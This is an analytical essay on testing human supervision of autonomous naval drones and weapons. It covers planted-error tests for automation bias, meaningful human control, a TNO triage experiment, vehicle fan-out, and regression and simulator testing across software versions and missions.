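Five errors are too few to measure how often a supervisor catches the machine's mistakes. If she catches two of the five, the 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 5% to 85%, whereas catching 40 out of 100 would narrow it to about 30% to 50%. But a machine that is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations would have to make 100,000 recommendations to produce 100 errors, and someone would have to identify those errors afterwards.

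Testers can get round this by planting errors. They collect wrong recommendations of the kinds that matter, such as an orange buoy labelled as a sailor, or a route that crosses the border because the chart is out of date. Experts with plenty of time agree on the right answer for each. The testers mix these cases into a stream of ordinary recommendations without telling the supervisor which they are, and record what she rejects, how long she takes and which information she opens. Airport security services test their staff the same way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

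When the software mistakes a buoy for a sailor, the supervisor may miss the error for two reasons. The buoy may look so much like a head in the water that nobody would have spotted the mistake, or she may have stopped looking once the software labelled it a sailor. The second cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. To separate the two, testers show the same images to a comparable group of supervisors without any recommendation. If that group identifies 80% of the buoys correctly and the group with the software identifies only 40%, the recommendations have halved detection. If both groups identify 40%, the buoys are too hard to recognise in the images, and the system needs a better camera.

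The software may still be worth having. Suppose supervisors with the software get 99% of cases right when its advice is right and 40% when it is wrong, and supervisors without it get 80% right in both situations. If 5% of the advice is wrong, supervisors with the software are right in 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 96% of cases, compared with 80% without it. But a navy that looks only at the average won't notice that the software halves supervisors' accuracy when its advice is wrong, and those are the cases they are there to catch.

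There is less evidence of automation bias in ethical decisions than its frequent mention suggests. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, cite an experiment by Textor and colleagues in which people kept some trust in an AI teammate even after it had recommended something unethical. Textor and colleagues suspected automation bias. However, the participants disagreed with the recommendation, as a good supervisor should, so their remaining trust shows a risk of bias in later decisions more than bias itself. Van den Bosch and colleagues also describe a study in which medical experts tended to distance themselves from decisions that a software agent had taken, although they had been told to stay critical. This is closer to automation bias, since people who don't regard a decision as theirs have less reason to check it.

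Planted errors also have weaknesses. Supervisors who see one in every 20 recommendations will expect errors, and may catch more of them than they would if errors came once a month. Supervisors who know that their rating depends on catching errors may reject anything slightly odd, so testers have to keep counting the good recommendations that supervisors reject. The test also includes only the kinds of error that testers thought of. If testers plant errors during real operations, as airports do, other software has to intercept the supervisor's approval so that a planted instruction to fire never reaches the weapon.

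### Tracking and tracing

A supervisor who catches every planted error might still lack control in a broader sense. She might be unable to correct a wrong assumption in the software, or not know what the drone will do after the radio fails. People debating autonomous weapons have asked for "meaningful human control", which requires more than having a human present. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, noted that policy-makers and engineers lacked a detailed theory of the term and proposed two conditions, both of which a system must meet.

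*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) calls one condition for such control "tracking". The system, including its operators and software, has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The paper compares this to a thermometer, whose mercury should move when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does.

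A system can produce good results without tracking the relevant facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its pictures stood in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. They borrow a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that you know something only if you would not have believed it if it were false. Applied to machines, this means asking what the system would have done if the relevant fact had been different.

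This suggests testing in pairs. The testers run the lifeboat mission twice, changing only whether a swimmer is in the water where the drone is about to drop a marker. The drone should behave differently when the swimmer is there. Then they change something that should not matter, such as the colour of the boat, and the drone should behave as before. If supervision is part of the system, they do the same with the supervisor in place, to see whether a change in her instructions leads to the right change in the drone's behaviour. The share of pairs handled correctly would be a usable metric for tracking, but somebody must first decide which facts are morally relevant and whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave that to be decided case by case.

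The other condition, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. The same person has to meet both requirements. If the programmers know that the drone confuses buoys with sailors but think that its use is the navy's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but does not know about this error, nobody is in meaningful control.

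Tracing can fail without any change to the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a cockpit fuel gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than there is. A crew that knows about the error can allow for it, but a new crew that hasn't been told will misread the gauge. This is one reason to repeat tests with different supervisors.

Testers can find out whether a commander meets the condition by questioning her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its range and accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, whether the mission needs closer supervision than usual, whether anyone can switch the weapon off immediately, how well its software resists tampering, and how well its operators have been trained. Testers could turn each item into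 questions with known answers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can in practice assess all of this merely because procedure requires it, which is a reason to check before launch.

Neither condition requires a person to operate the system directly. A drone that has lost its radio link can still be under meaningful human control if its orders cover the situations it meets and the commander understood its limits when she launched it, so the idea suits long missions at sea. But it also allows a mission to be wrong while fully under human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the law of war and uses it anyway to gain a military advantage. They conclude that the weapon satisfies both conditions, because it does what she wants and she understands what she is doing.

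### From a theory to a checklist

The thirteen researchers behind *Meaningful human control*, most of them at Delft University of Technology, tried to turn the two conditions into properties that engineers can design for:

- The system has an explicit domain of morally loaded situations in which it may operate, and it stays within that domain.
- The people and the machine have appropriate and compatible pictures of the situation and of each other.
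- Each person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system.
- Explicit links connect what the machine does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

They extended the idea of a domain from driverless cars, whose makers specify the roads and weather in which the software may drive. For the lifeboat drone, the specification would cover currents and wind, as well as whether it may operate where armed vessels are present or where survivors outnumber the places in the rescue boat.

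To test whether the supervisor understands what the drone will do, a tester can freeze a simulation, ask her where the drone is heading and what it will do if the radio fails now, and compare her answers with the software's actual plan. This takes few resources and can expose a misunderstanding before it causes an accident, but the questions may prompt her to think about something she would otherwise have ignored.

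A supervisor's ability to intervene often depends on a few seconds. Suppose the drone will cross the border in 20 seconds, and the supervisor needs 15 seconds to notice, 10 to decide and 10 for her command to take effect, or 35 in total. She has the authority to stop it but not the ability, so a report that lists her as responsible for border crossings is misleading. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give a similar example of an imaginary car whose driver has to watch the road constantly and be ready to take over. The manufacturer advertises how well the car drives itself, and the car doesn't check whether the driver is paying attention.

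Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues made the list by collecting and grouping ideas from several disciplines. It is a reasonable set of questions, but they did not test whether systems with all four properties cause less harm.

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, by Simeon Calvert of Delft, derives nine principles from a review of work on defence, automated driving and healthcare and from consultations with six experts. The principles include tracking and tracing, treating the machine and its surroundings as one system, involving a wide range of stakeholders, clearly dividing tasks between human and machine, and updating the system after each evaluation. Calvert adds redundancy, meaning backups for when a person or a component fails, and notes that earlier theory of meaningful human control left it out.

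The framework arranges people by how directly they influence the machine. The user and any remote supervisor are closest to it. Designers, manufacturers and trainers come next, then regulators and government, and finally society, whose expectations influence all the others. To apply the framework, an evaluator first identifies these groups and asks what each can do, what each knows and how each could improve the system. The evaluator then traces the chain of control from people to machine, checks whether the machine's behaviour matches those people's reasons, adapts the result to the laws and risks of the field, and has the people concerned review it.

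For the lifeboat drone, this exercise could show that the only person able to correct a faulty chart works for a supplier and is unavailable at weekends. An evaluation of the commander's screen alone would miss that. Calvert presents the framework as guidance for design and evaluation, and it doesn't produce a score. Calvert and colleagues have separately proposed a score for automated driving that estimates how much control each person involved can exert, but such scores still depend heavily on the field.

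Calvert discusses a more basic objection from Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation. She argues that people make mistakes when they supervise machines and that machines do some tasks better, so authorities should certify that a weapon performs well enough and rely less on a human to control it. Her argument is strongest for quick, well-defined tasks in which human intervention mostly adds errors, and planted-error tests could identify those tasks. Calvert replies that certification is itself a form of human control, since people set the standard and answer for it. That is true, but it concedes part of Cummings's point, because the certifier is not there when a swimmer appears beside the lifeboat. Certification also requires tests that cover such cases, and nobody has established rigorous methods for testing these systems.

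Governments have not settled the matter either. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, NATO's research organisation published a study of meaningful human control in January 2026. Nordic Defence Sector reports that the study found broad agreement that such control is necessary, but differing views on what it means in practice. The study's research group advises against treating control as something a system simply has or lacks.

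### The TNO triage experiment

Van den Bosch and colleagues went further than most and tried to measure control in an experiment. They divided it into three components:

- Subjective control is how far the person leading the team feels in control.
- Normative control is how far she gets the team to follow rules that an outside authority has set.
- Moral control is how far she gets the team to act according to her own moral values.

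The researchers chose medical triage as the task, partly because it forces people to make choices with moral consequences. In February 2021, during the second wave of Covid-19 in the Netherlands, 21 volunteers played a doctor in an overwhelmed hospital. They were 27 years old on average, with higher education and no medical background. For each patient, they chose between intensive care (three beds), an ordinary ward (six beds) and treatment at home. Patients arrived quickly, 16 in each round, and participants had guidelines for weighing symptoms, fitness and certain social factors. For example, a nurse infected at work had some priority over a similar patient with another job.

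Every participant began with a round alone. Three more rounds followed in random order, each with a different division of work between the person and a software agent:

- In the advice design, the agent supplied statistics and a recommendation, and the participant decided. The experimenters warned that the advice might contain errors.
- In the shared design, the participant and the agent divided the patients. The agent handed back those it couldn't rank clearly and offered to hand back those for whom it had no suitable bed.
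- In the advance-instruction design, the agent decided on every patient according to rules and values it had received beforehand.

The last design resembles a drone that follows instructions set before launch and has no radio link. To obtain the values for those instructions, the experimenters asked each participant after the first round whether age, sex, family situation and profession should count, and in which direction.

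Under the agent's formula, a small detail of such instructions could determine where a patient was treated. The formula gave one point for mild symptoms, two for moderate and three for severe. It then added a priority between −1 and +1, the average of five ratings for fitness and the four social factors. Three points or more meant intensive care, two or more meant the ward, and less than two meant home. A severely ill patient therefore qualified for intensive care with a priority of zero but not with −0.1. At that boundary, a patient could miss out on intensive care for being single instead of married. A participant who said that married parents deserved "some" preference probably did not have that in mind, and she would not have learned of it from the procedure.

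To measure subjective control, Van den Bosch and colleagues gave participants questionnaires and showed them four of their patients again, asking how content they were with each decision. For normative control, an ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience judged in advance which decisions would comply with the guidelines for each of the 64 patients. For moral control, the researchers checked whether each decision matched the participant's stated values, scoring +1 for a match, −1 for a mismatch and 0 if the decision was unrelated to those values.

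| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Feeling of control | No significant difference between designs |
| Contentment with decisions | No significant difference between designs |
| Compliance with guidelines | Highest in the shared design, then advice; lowest alone, and not significantly better with advance instructions |
| Match with own values | Close to zero in every design |
| Moral load (effort spent on moral considerations) | Lowest with advance instructions |

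According to the paper's abstract, participants could exercise more control when they received advice or shared the patients. The guideline scores support that, but the participants' own ratings of control do not. When the agent took every decision, participants liked the task less, found the collaboration less believable and felt less moral load, yet they did not report significantly less control. With so few participants, a real difference could have gone undetected. Even so, a commander's report that she feels in control is weak evidence that she is.

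The feeling was also inconsistent with other things the participants said. In the questionnaires they reported a fairly good overview and not too much time pressure, but in conversation with the experimenter many admitted that they found the task difficult, and some worried about whether they had done the right thing. Van den Bosch and colleagues are particularly suspicious of one question, which asked whether "my decisions" had resulted in a good distribution of care. A participant could agree because the agent had done well, or because she was thinking only of the patients she had handled herself.

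The guideline scores are more informative but also need careful interpretation. Only 54% of all decisions complied, largely because there were too few beds for everyone who should have had one. Some participants also seem to have broken the guidelines on purpose, sending a severely ill but fit patient to the ward because they expected a sicker patient to need the last intensive-care bed soon. The nurse had judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free, so these decisions counted as violations. A supervisor who lets a drone briefly leave its search area to look at a flare could be marked down in the same way. To distinguish judgement from carelessness, testers have to score each decision in its circumstances, which takes much more expert time.

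Compliance also depends on how well the agent works, so the poor result with advance instructions may be due as much to the agent's crude formula as to the absence of a human. The shared design used the same kind of agent and did best, which suggests that handing difficult cases back to a person helped.

The moral control scores failed altogether, as the researchers acknowledge. They think asking people directly about their values prompted too little reflection. The round with advance instructions suggests a further problem. The agent's formula included the participant's values in that round, so a working measure should have found some match, but the average was −0.14. One likely reason is that the scoring, as the paper describes it, ignored how ill the patient was. If a participant favoured married patients and the team sent home a married patient with mild symptoms, that counted as a breach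 of her values, even though nobody would have given him a bed. A better test would compare pairs of equally ill patients who differ in one respect, as for tracking.

Measuring survival produces yet another ranking of the designs. More simulated patients survived under the advice and shared designs than under the others, and advice appears statistically to have done best, although the shared design had higher compliance. The model that decided who survived was invented for the experiment and has no medical validity, so the results provide little evidence about hospitals. They do show that the best design depends on whether one measures survival or compliance.

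Comparisons with the first round are weaker than those among the other three, because everyone worked alone in that round and may have improved with practice. The experiment also didn't measure automation bias. The researchers could have used the nurse's judgements to count how often participants accepted advice that broke the guidelines, and deliberately added more such advice if there was too little.

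### How many vehicles one person can supervise

The participants in the shared design looked after one stream of patients, but a supervisor of unmanned vehicles may have several machines, and each additional one leaves less time for the others. *A metric taxonomy for supervisory control of unmanned vehicles* calls for joint measures of the human and the machines. The number of vehicles one person can handle is such a measure because it depends on both.

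Engineers estimate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. This is a measure of its neglect tolerance. Interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to get it back on track. If she spends 30 seconds on a vehicle that can then manage alone for 120 seconds, she has time for four others before she must return to it. The total is called fan-out:

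fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

which gives 120 ÷ 30 + 1, or five vehicles.

The calculation assumes that each vehicle needs attention at regular intervals, which may be accurate enough for keeping a search pattern straight. But if a swimmer may appear beside any of the vehicles, the vehicles can't recognise swimmers, and somebody has to react within 30 seconds, then the supervisor can't leave any vehicle alone for longer than that. The fan-out falls to 30 ÷ 30 + 1, or two. Each vehicle can still navigate unattended for two minutes, but the ethical need to respond to swimmers sets the shorter limit.

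This example, with invented figures, illustrates "ethical neglect tolerance", a term Miller and Baltzer introduced. The concept is useful because a manufacturer can honestly advertise one operator for five vehicles on the basis of navigation tests, and a navy can then reduce its crews accordingly.

The result depends on what counts as an interaction. If a five-second glance is enough to spot a swimmer, and she never has to do more than glance, the fan-out is 30 ÷ 5 + 1, or seven. Testers can check whether five seconds is enough by planting swimmers in the pictures and varying how long supervisors look.

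The formula also overestimates how many vehicles she can handle. At a fan-out of five, she is busy every second of her watch and has no time to answer a question. The formula also leaves out the time she needs to remember what the next vehicle was doing. If switching takes ten seconds, each vehicle takes 40 seconds of a 150-second cycle, and she can handle only three.

A supervisor can oversee more vehicles if they call her for help, so that she doesn't have to keep checking them. Suppose each of five vehicles calls twice an hour and each call takes 30 seconds. For any one vehicle, the other four occupy her for 240 seconds an hour, so about one in 15 of its calls comes while she is dealing with another. That may be acceptable if she can postpone all routine work. However, her control then depends on the vehicles' ability to recognise ethically important events. If they miss one swimmer in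 ten, she will never hear about that swimmer, however attentive she is, and her record of answering calls won't show the miss.

Workload is an ambiguous measure because a supervisor with too much of it can't check properly, while one with too little may have stopped supervising. In the TNO experiment, moral load was lowest when the agent decided everything, but compliance was also the lowest of the three arrangements that involved an agent. A designer trying to relieve the operator would have counted the low load as a success.

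### Stress and long watches

All these measurements come from people who know that no lives are at stake. Each TNO participant sat in a quiet room and made decisions about 64 imaginary patients, or watched an agent make them. A supervisor at sea may watch an empty screen for four hours, then have 20 seconds to decide about a real person, and do the same again the next night on little sleep. Someone who catches 80% of planted errors in a half-hour test may catch far fewer at the end of such a watch.

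Van den Bosch and colleagues tried to make participants feel the moral weight of their decisions. They gave every patient a face and a short life story, kept beds scarce, and ran the experiment while Dutch newspapers were debating the same choices that participants had to make. This worked to some extent, and several participants described some of their decisions as oppressive. But the time pressure was apparently too mild, and the researchers think that cards with text and a photograph may not arouse enough feeling. They suggest using film clips or live actors, and they note that people with medical training might have kept better control. Afterwards, participants could take the decision again in a reconstruction of the scene and explain it in an interview, instead of rating how they had felt on a five-point scale.

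Another approach is to monitor the supervisor while she works. STEADFAST, the Dutch project for which Longo wrote the review, is developing ways to estimate an operator's mental state, for example from electrical activity in the brain, so that a swarm of drones can take over tasks when she is overloaded. Longo reports no test results. The signal would be another proxy, so testers would have to show that supervisors miss more planted errors when it indicates overload. They would also have to show that it can distinguish calm from boredom.

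A supervisor is most likely to be overloaded when several things go wrong at once, which is also when ethically difficult decisions are most likely. A system that takes over her tasks at that moment may improve every performance figure while also taking away the decisions she is there to make. Longo argues that developers should also judge such systems by whether they preserve the operator's capacity for moral judgement. They could let the machine take over navigation and routine messages but never the approval of a target, then plant errors to test whether the lighter workload improves her approval decisions.

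Nothing so far replaces a test that lasts as long as the watch. Testers could plant errors in the first and last hours and compare the share that supervisors catch in each. To reliably detect a fall from 80% to 60%, they would need about 80 planted errors in each hour. Forty supervisors would be enough if each faced two errors per hour and one person's two results were roughly independent. Most of the cost would be paying 40 trained people for a whole watch, which is probably why short sessions with volunteers are much more common. Until a navy pays for such a test, the commander can limit watches to a length that has already been tested, or have a second person check the most important decisions.

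## Repeating the tests across software versions, supervisors and missions

Suppose the navy does pay for full-length watches and learns how well its supervisors work with the lifeboat drone. A month later the manufacturer updates the drone's image recognition, two of the supervisors move to another ship, and the commander wants to send the drone after pirates. Any of these changes could outdate the results. The last of Brutzman and Blais's three questions is how to assemble standard missions into test suites that keep confirming success as a system ages. The NPS group had already written four candidate missions, of which Sailor Overboard is the easiest.

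### The lifeboat and the pirates

In Sailor Overboard, the drone stays close enough to the ship for an operator to take the controls. In the lifeboat mission, it goes over the horizon, where it may lose contact and has to respond to low fuel while several other constraints apply. Brutzman and colleagues found that constraints can coexist in one order but need careful design. They also thought it feasible to pass control to another vessel partway through the mission. For testers, a handover adds a supervisor who did not write the orders and may never have seen them.

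The pirate mission adds weapons to the unmanned craft, which have to overtake a gang in small boats that is trying to capture a merchant ship. The search and approach come first, then a warning, and only then an attack. A human has to confirm who is in the boats and order any lethal force. The craft have to operate with restraint throughout the mission, which can last a long time.

The craft may also run low on ammunition, and Brutzman and colleagues leave open whether the craft should then fight to the finish or stand in reserve. Testers cannot score this situation until a commander decides what the craft should do, so writing the test forces her to decide before the mission.

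### A warship's signals from a hospital ship

In the last mission, armed unmanned craft patrolling around a naval force encounter the hospital ship that an adversary has disguised with a warship's signals. Brutzman and colleagues wrote two versions of the craft's orders and compared the outcomes.

Under the simpler orders, the craft's sensors pick up a threatening signal, their software selects a counterattack, and a swarm attacks the hospital ship. This is a war crime, and the navy would probably respond by withdrawing all its unmanned systems from service.

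The other version follows the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of decision-making developed by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. The craft pick up the same signal, but they first have to classify its source as friend, foe, neutral or unknown, and check the signal against other information. A human then has to confirm the classification and authorise lethal force. Nobody does, so the craft hold their fire, report the threat and start searching for whoever is responsible.

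The comparison shows that the orders can determine the outcome even when the sensors work perfectly. The craft detect the signal correctly in both versions, but only the simpler orders let them attack based on it alone. The comparison also shows that the group's mission language can express the safeguards.

However, the test gives no failure rate, because Brutzman and colleagues wrote its outcome into the script. If the identification step missed the deception 10% of the time, and the supervisor wrongly approved an attack in 20% of those cases, the craft would attack the hospital ship in 2% of such encounters. If the supervisor trusted the machine's label and approved an attack in 80% of those cases, the figure would be 8%. Nobody can tell from the script which figure is closer to the truth.

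The script also introduces identification and human approval at the same time, so it does not show how much each contributes. Testers could measure their separate effects by running the mission with both safeguards, with neither, and with each one alone.

Brutzman and colleagues add that the second version speeds up the defence of the force. That may be true if it saves the force from wasting time and weapons on the wrong ship, but the comparison includes no timings, and both safeguards take time. Required approval protects the hospital ship only if the supervisor has time to think, and according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), an incoming missile may leave an operator too little time to respond effectively.

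A machine that never fires would pass the hospital ship test every time, so a test suite also needs cases where holding fire is a mistake. In October 2000, al-Qaeda attackers in Yemen blew up a small, disguised boat full of explosives beside the destroyer USS Cole. Brutzman and colleagues write that the crew's rules of engagement hindered their response. Testers could add a similar disguised attacker, as well as a real warship, and count how often the craft and their supervisor fail to defend the force.

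### Four levels of qualification

Brutzman and colleagues used the four missions to draw up levels at which a navy could qualify an unmanned system:

| Level | What the system may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | Save lives in close coordination with the commander | Sailor overboard |
| 2. Intermediate | Save lives a long way from the commander | Search and rescue |
| 3. Advanced | Use lifesaving or lethal force over long periods, with restraint | Counter-piracy |
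| 4. Operational standard | Use such force where an opponent interferes or deceives | Protecting a naval force |

The scale is easy to understand, and it prevents a system from carrying weapons if it has only followed a lifeboat. But each step changes several things at once, so it is hard to judge any one ability from a system's level. A craft that recognizes that the hospital ship's signals are false may still be poor at following a lifeboat for five hours without a radio. The navy should therefore require a level 4 system to pass the tests for the lower levels too. None of the four missions includes lifesaving under deception, so the navy might also want to test that, for instance with a false distress beacon.

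Brutzman and colleagues also do not specify how many runs a system needs at each level or how many it may fail. They are unclear about communications too, because their general description of the intermediate category assumes real-time contact, while their design for the lifeboat mission allows for losing it. A commander whose drone has qualified at level 2 needs to know which of these conditions the testers tried.

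### What a regression suite contains

Software engineers rerun a set of tests, called a regression suite, after every change to check that whatever worked before still works. Each test needs a fixed scenario, an expected result and a log.

For the hospital ship, the scenario would include the mission order, the ships' positions, the weather, the false signal and, if the test runs in a simulator, the random numbers it used. Expected results might include "no weapon release without human authorisation" and "threat report within 60 seconds". The log has to contain enough detail to check both later. In a 2021 project summary, Brutzman and colleagues warned that without a strategy for keeping such data, all experiments, real or virtual, are "unrepeatable, transient". They wanted to archive mission orders, vehicle tracks and sensor records together.

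*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare* (Brutzman, 2020) also calls for tests that try to provoke a machine into breaking its constraints, and for a certification record for each version of its hardware and software. The report lists the tests and their expected results as future work.

According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), developers who train an AI model several times on the same data may get a different model each time. A test result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested. Testers should treat a retrained model as a new version and rerun the tests, even if nobody has changed the code or the data.

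Some systems could keep learning in service. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Such a vehicle might later avoid brown ground that it could easily cross. It might also lose the ability to handle rare but important situations because it meets mostly common ones. Its test results show only how it behaved when it was tested. The simplest precaution is to switch off learning during missions and let the vehicle learn only between tests, though it will then adapt more slowly.

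Manufacturers may update software weekly or daily, which is too often for a full set of trials at sea. The department suggests separating safety-critical code from the rest, so that testers can test other changes more briefly. This could save a lot of work, but it depends on knowing which changes affect safety. For example, an engineer might consider video compression noncritical, although it alters the images that the target recognition system receives.

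### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the lifeboat drone fails on 2% of its missions, and testers want to know whether an update has raised this to 6%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The number of runs they need for each version is roughly

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ (0.06 − 0.02)²

or about 300. The 1.645 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle part measures how much the results vary by chance. The difference between the two rates is squared, so small changes are expensive to detect.

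If the navy wants this precision for every combination of five software versions, four supervisors and four missions, it needs 5 × 4 × 4 × 300, or 24,000 runs. Each supervisor would take part in 6,000 of them. At one six-hour mission a day, with no days off, that would take more than 16 years.

The navy may not need a separate result for every combination. If an update affects all supervisors and missions alike, testers can spread 300 runs per version across the 16 combinations of supervisor and mission, about 19 runs each, so five versions take only 1,500 runs. But the tests include different missions to find changes that affect only some of them, and this plan can easily miss those changes. If the update raises failures from 2% to 6% in the pirate mission and nowhere else, the overall rate rises only to 3%, and testers have about a one-in-five chance of detecting the increase with 300 runs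 per version.

### Running the tests in a simulator

A simulator can run the drone's software thousands of times overnight, and it can give two versions the same waves, currents and lifeboat. Testers can then look for missions that the old version passed and the new one fails. Suppose five missions have different results, and all five changed from pass to fail. If the update were as likely to help as to harm, the chance of this would be 1 in 32. In the best case for detection, where the update breaks some missions and fixes none, running about 170 scenarios on both versions would be enough to detect the rise in the failure rate from 2% to 6%.

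The supervisor cannot work faster in a simulator. Testers could skip the quiet hours and show her only the moments when she has to decide. At two minutes each, her 6,000 runs would take 200 hours, which is demanding but possible. But the results would not show how alert she is at the end of a long watch. Testers could also replace her with a software model of a supervisor, but they would then have to show that the model makes the same mistakes she does.

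The Department of Defense recommends combining "live" tests of real systems, "virtual" tests that often put real people in a simulated setting, and "constructive" tests that use only models. Testers start mainly with models and add people and real equipment as the system matures. For the lifeboat drone, this might mean thousands of runs on a computer, a few hundred with supervisors at simulated consoles, and thirty at sea.

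The runs at sea also test the simulator. If it predicts a failure rate of 2% and the drone fails three of thirty missions, the prediction is probably wrong, because at that rate three or more failures would happen only about 2% of the time. Thirty successes would be much weaker evidence that the prediction is right, because by the rule of three the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%.

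Testers can learn more from thirty sea trials by choosing conditions in which the simulator's prediction could easily prove wrong. If the simulated drone loses the boat in waves above three metres, they should try waves just below and above that height. They can also compare measurements, such as the distance at which the drone first detects the boat, instead of only counting passes. A simulator that predicts detection at 800 metres is wrong if the real drone detects the boat at 300, even if the drone finds the boat every time.

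A simulator that was accurate for the old camera may be inaccurate for a new one. The manual therefore required testers to validate their simulators and track changes to the simulators' hardware and software. If both the simulator and the drone change between tests, testers have to run the old version of the drone in the new simulator to tell which change affected the score.

### Choosing combinations and stopping early

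Testers can also leave out most of the combinations. Five versions, four supervisors and four missions make 80 combinations, but testers can choose 20 that pair every version with every supervisor and every mission, and every supervisor with every mission. At 300 runs per combination, this reduces the total from 24,000 runs to 6,000.

This "pairwise" testing saves far more runs when there are many conditions. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions or trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, bystanders and enemy action. Ten conditions with ten settings each give ten billion combinations, but about 120 well-chosen runs can include every pair of settings.

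Pairwise testing assumes that a problem appears whenever two particular settings are combined. It can miss a fault that occurs only when fog, a failed radio and a second lifeboat are all present. One run per pair can also miss a fault that appears only one time in ten. Testers can partly make up for this by adding combinations of three or more conditions that experienced sailors consider dangerous.

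Testers can also save runs by stopping as soon as the answer is clear. In a sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, testers update a score after each run. To distinguish a failure rate of 2% from one of 6%, with the same error limits as before, they add 1.10 for each failure and subtract 0.042 for each success. If the score reaches 2.77, the drone fails the test. If it falls to −1.56, the drone passes.

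A drone that succeeds every time passes after 38 runs, and one that fails its first three runs is rejected immediately. The test takes about 70 runs on average, compared with about 130 for a fixed-length test against the same standard. Both numbers are well below 300 because the old version's 2% is treated as known. The shorter test saves runs, but individual results are somewhat less certain. A drone that fails 6% of the time has nearly a one-in-ten chance of getting through 38 runs without a failure.

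Testers should randomize the order of the conditions, because if they begin with calm weather, the drone may pass before it flies in a storm. They also have to set the stopping rule in advance. If they keep checking an ordinary statistical test and stop when the result looks good, they will approve too many bad drones.

### When a suite goes stale

A test suite can become less useful even if every test in it still works. Developers may overfit their drone to the suite by correcting its behaviour in each scenario it fails. A supervisor who has approved an attack on the hospital ship will recognise the trick next time, and testers cannot reset her memory as they can reset software.

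The usual remedy is to keep some scenarios secret. *DoD Manual 5000.101* required an independent set of test data that shared no examples with the developers' data and that the developers never saw. The set had to include unfamiliar conditions and grow over time. The Department of Defense also wanted a "trusted agent" to help maintain the data, so that the manufacturer would not be in charge of testing its own system.

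Keeping the test missions secret offers less protection if developers can take the test repeatedly. Suppose a manufacturer submits 20 versions of its software to a hidden suite of 300 missions. Each version has a true failure rate of 4%, and chance decides which missions it fails. The versions will average 12 failures, but the best will typically have about six, which looks like a failure rate of 2%. If the manufacturer ships that version to the navy, the drone will still fail 4% of the time. Testers can avoid this by limiting the number of attempts and running the chosen version on missions they have never used before.

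Testers can also change the details of a scenario while keeping its purpose. Software like REBAR's can produce thousands of variants, but a supervisor will still recognise the hospital ship if only the weather and positions change at random, so testers have to vary the story for her. For example, the false signals might come from a fishing boat, or the hospital ship might be genuine while a warship hides behind it.

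The job may also change. Engineers designed the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb for fixed targets such as buildings, but crews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. Navies will probably find new uses for drones too, and a test suite for the original job cannot show whether the drone is fit for the new one. The manual required programme managers to set criteria in advance for when a system in service needs more testing. For the lifeboat drone, these might include a new sensor, a new area of operation or a change in the rules of engagement.

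Incidents in service are a good source of new tests because they include things that nobody thought of. If the drone follows an orange buoy on a real mission, testers can rebuild the scene from the drone's recordings. They should first confirm that the old software fails in the rebuilt scene, since otherwise the scene does not reproduce the fault. Once the developers have fixed the fault, testers can try other buoys, other light and a floating lifejacket, to check that the drone has not just been taught to ignore one orange buoy. Testers can only do this if the drone recorded enough, so the navy has to arrange the recording before it sends the drone out.

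Adding tests makes it harder to compare scores over time. A drone that passes 294 of 300 missions scores 98%. If testers then add 30 missions based on incidents and the drone passes half of them, its score falls to 309 out of 330, or about 94%, although the drone has not changed. Testers can keep the original 300 missions as a fixed core and report the new ones separately. Scores on the core show whether the drone is getting better or worse, while scores on the new missions better predict how it will perform in service.

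### Test ranges and test policy

The armed forces run live tests on ranges, which are large areas of land, sea or air with instruments to record what happens. Brutzman and Blais recommended *Necessary DoD Range Capabilities to Ensure Operational Superiority of U.S. Defense Systems* (2021), a National Academies study of American ranges, to the other participants at the AAAI symposium. The study found that ranges were short of staff and physical capacity, that much of their equipment was old, and that encroachment by other activities was limiting their work. The National Academies reported that Raymond O'Toole, the Pentagon's acting head of operational testing, said at a workshop for the study in January 2021 that ranges had not kept pace with demand, new technology or the abilities of adversaries.

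The National Academies proposed a special fund for running and modernising the ranges. A second study, begun in August 2021, looked at simulation and the capacity to test new technologies, but it is classified.

Inside Defense reports that the Pentagon's testing office has also found no American range ready to test fully autonomous or AI systems realistically. Testers have turned to portable kits instead. These could suit the lifeboat drone, because testers can take them to the waters where the drone will work. But for a live test at level 4, a navy would also need a hospital ship and an opponent who jams the radio, which a kit does not provide.

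Newer official accounts describe capacity more optimistically but give few details. In its September 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense describes investments in computing, faster networks and wireless software updates for its test sites. The department left the chapter on which ranges can test autonomous systems for a later edition.

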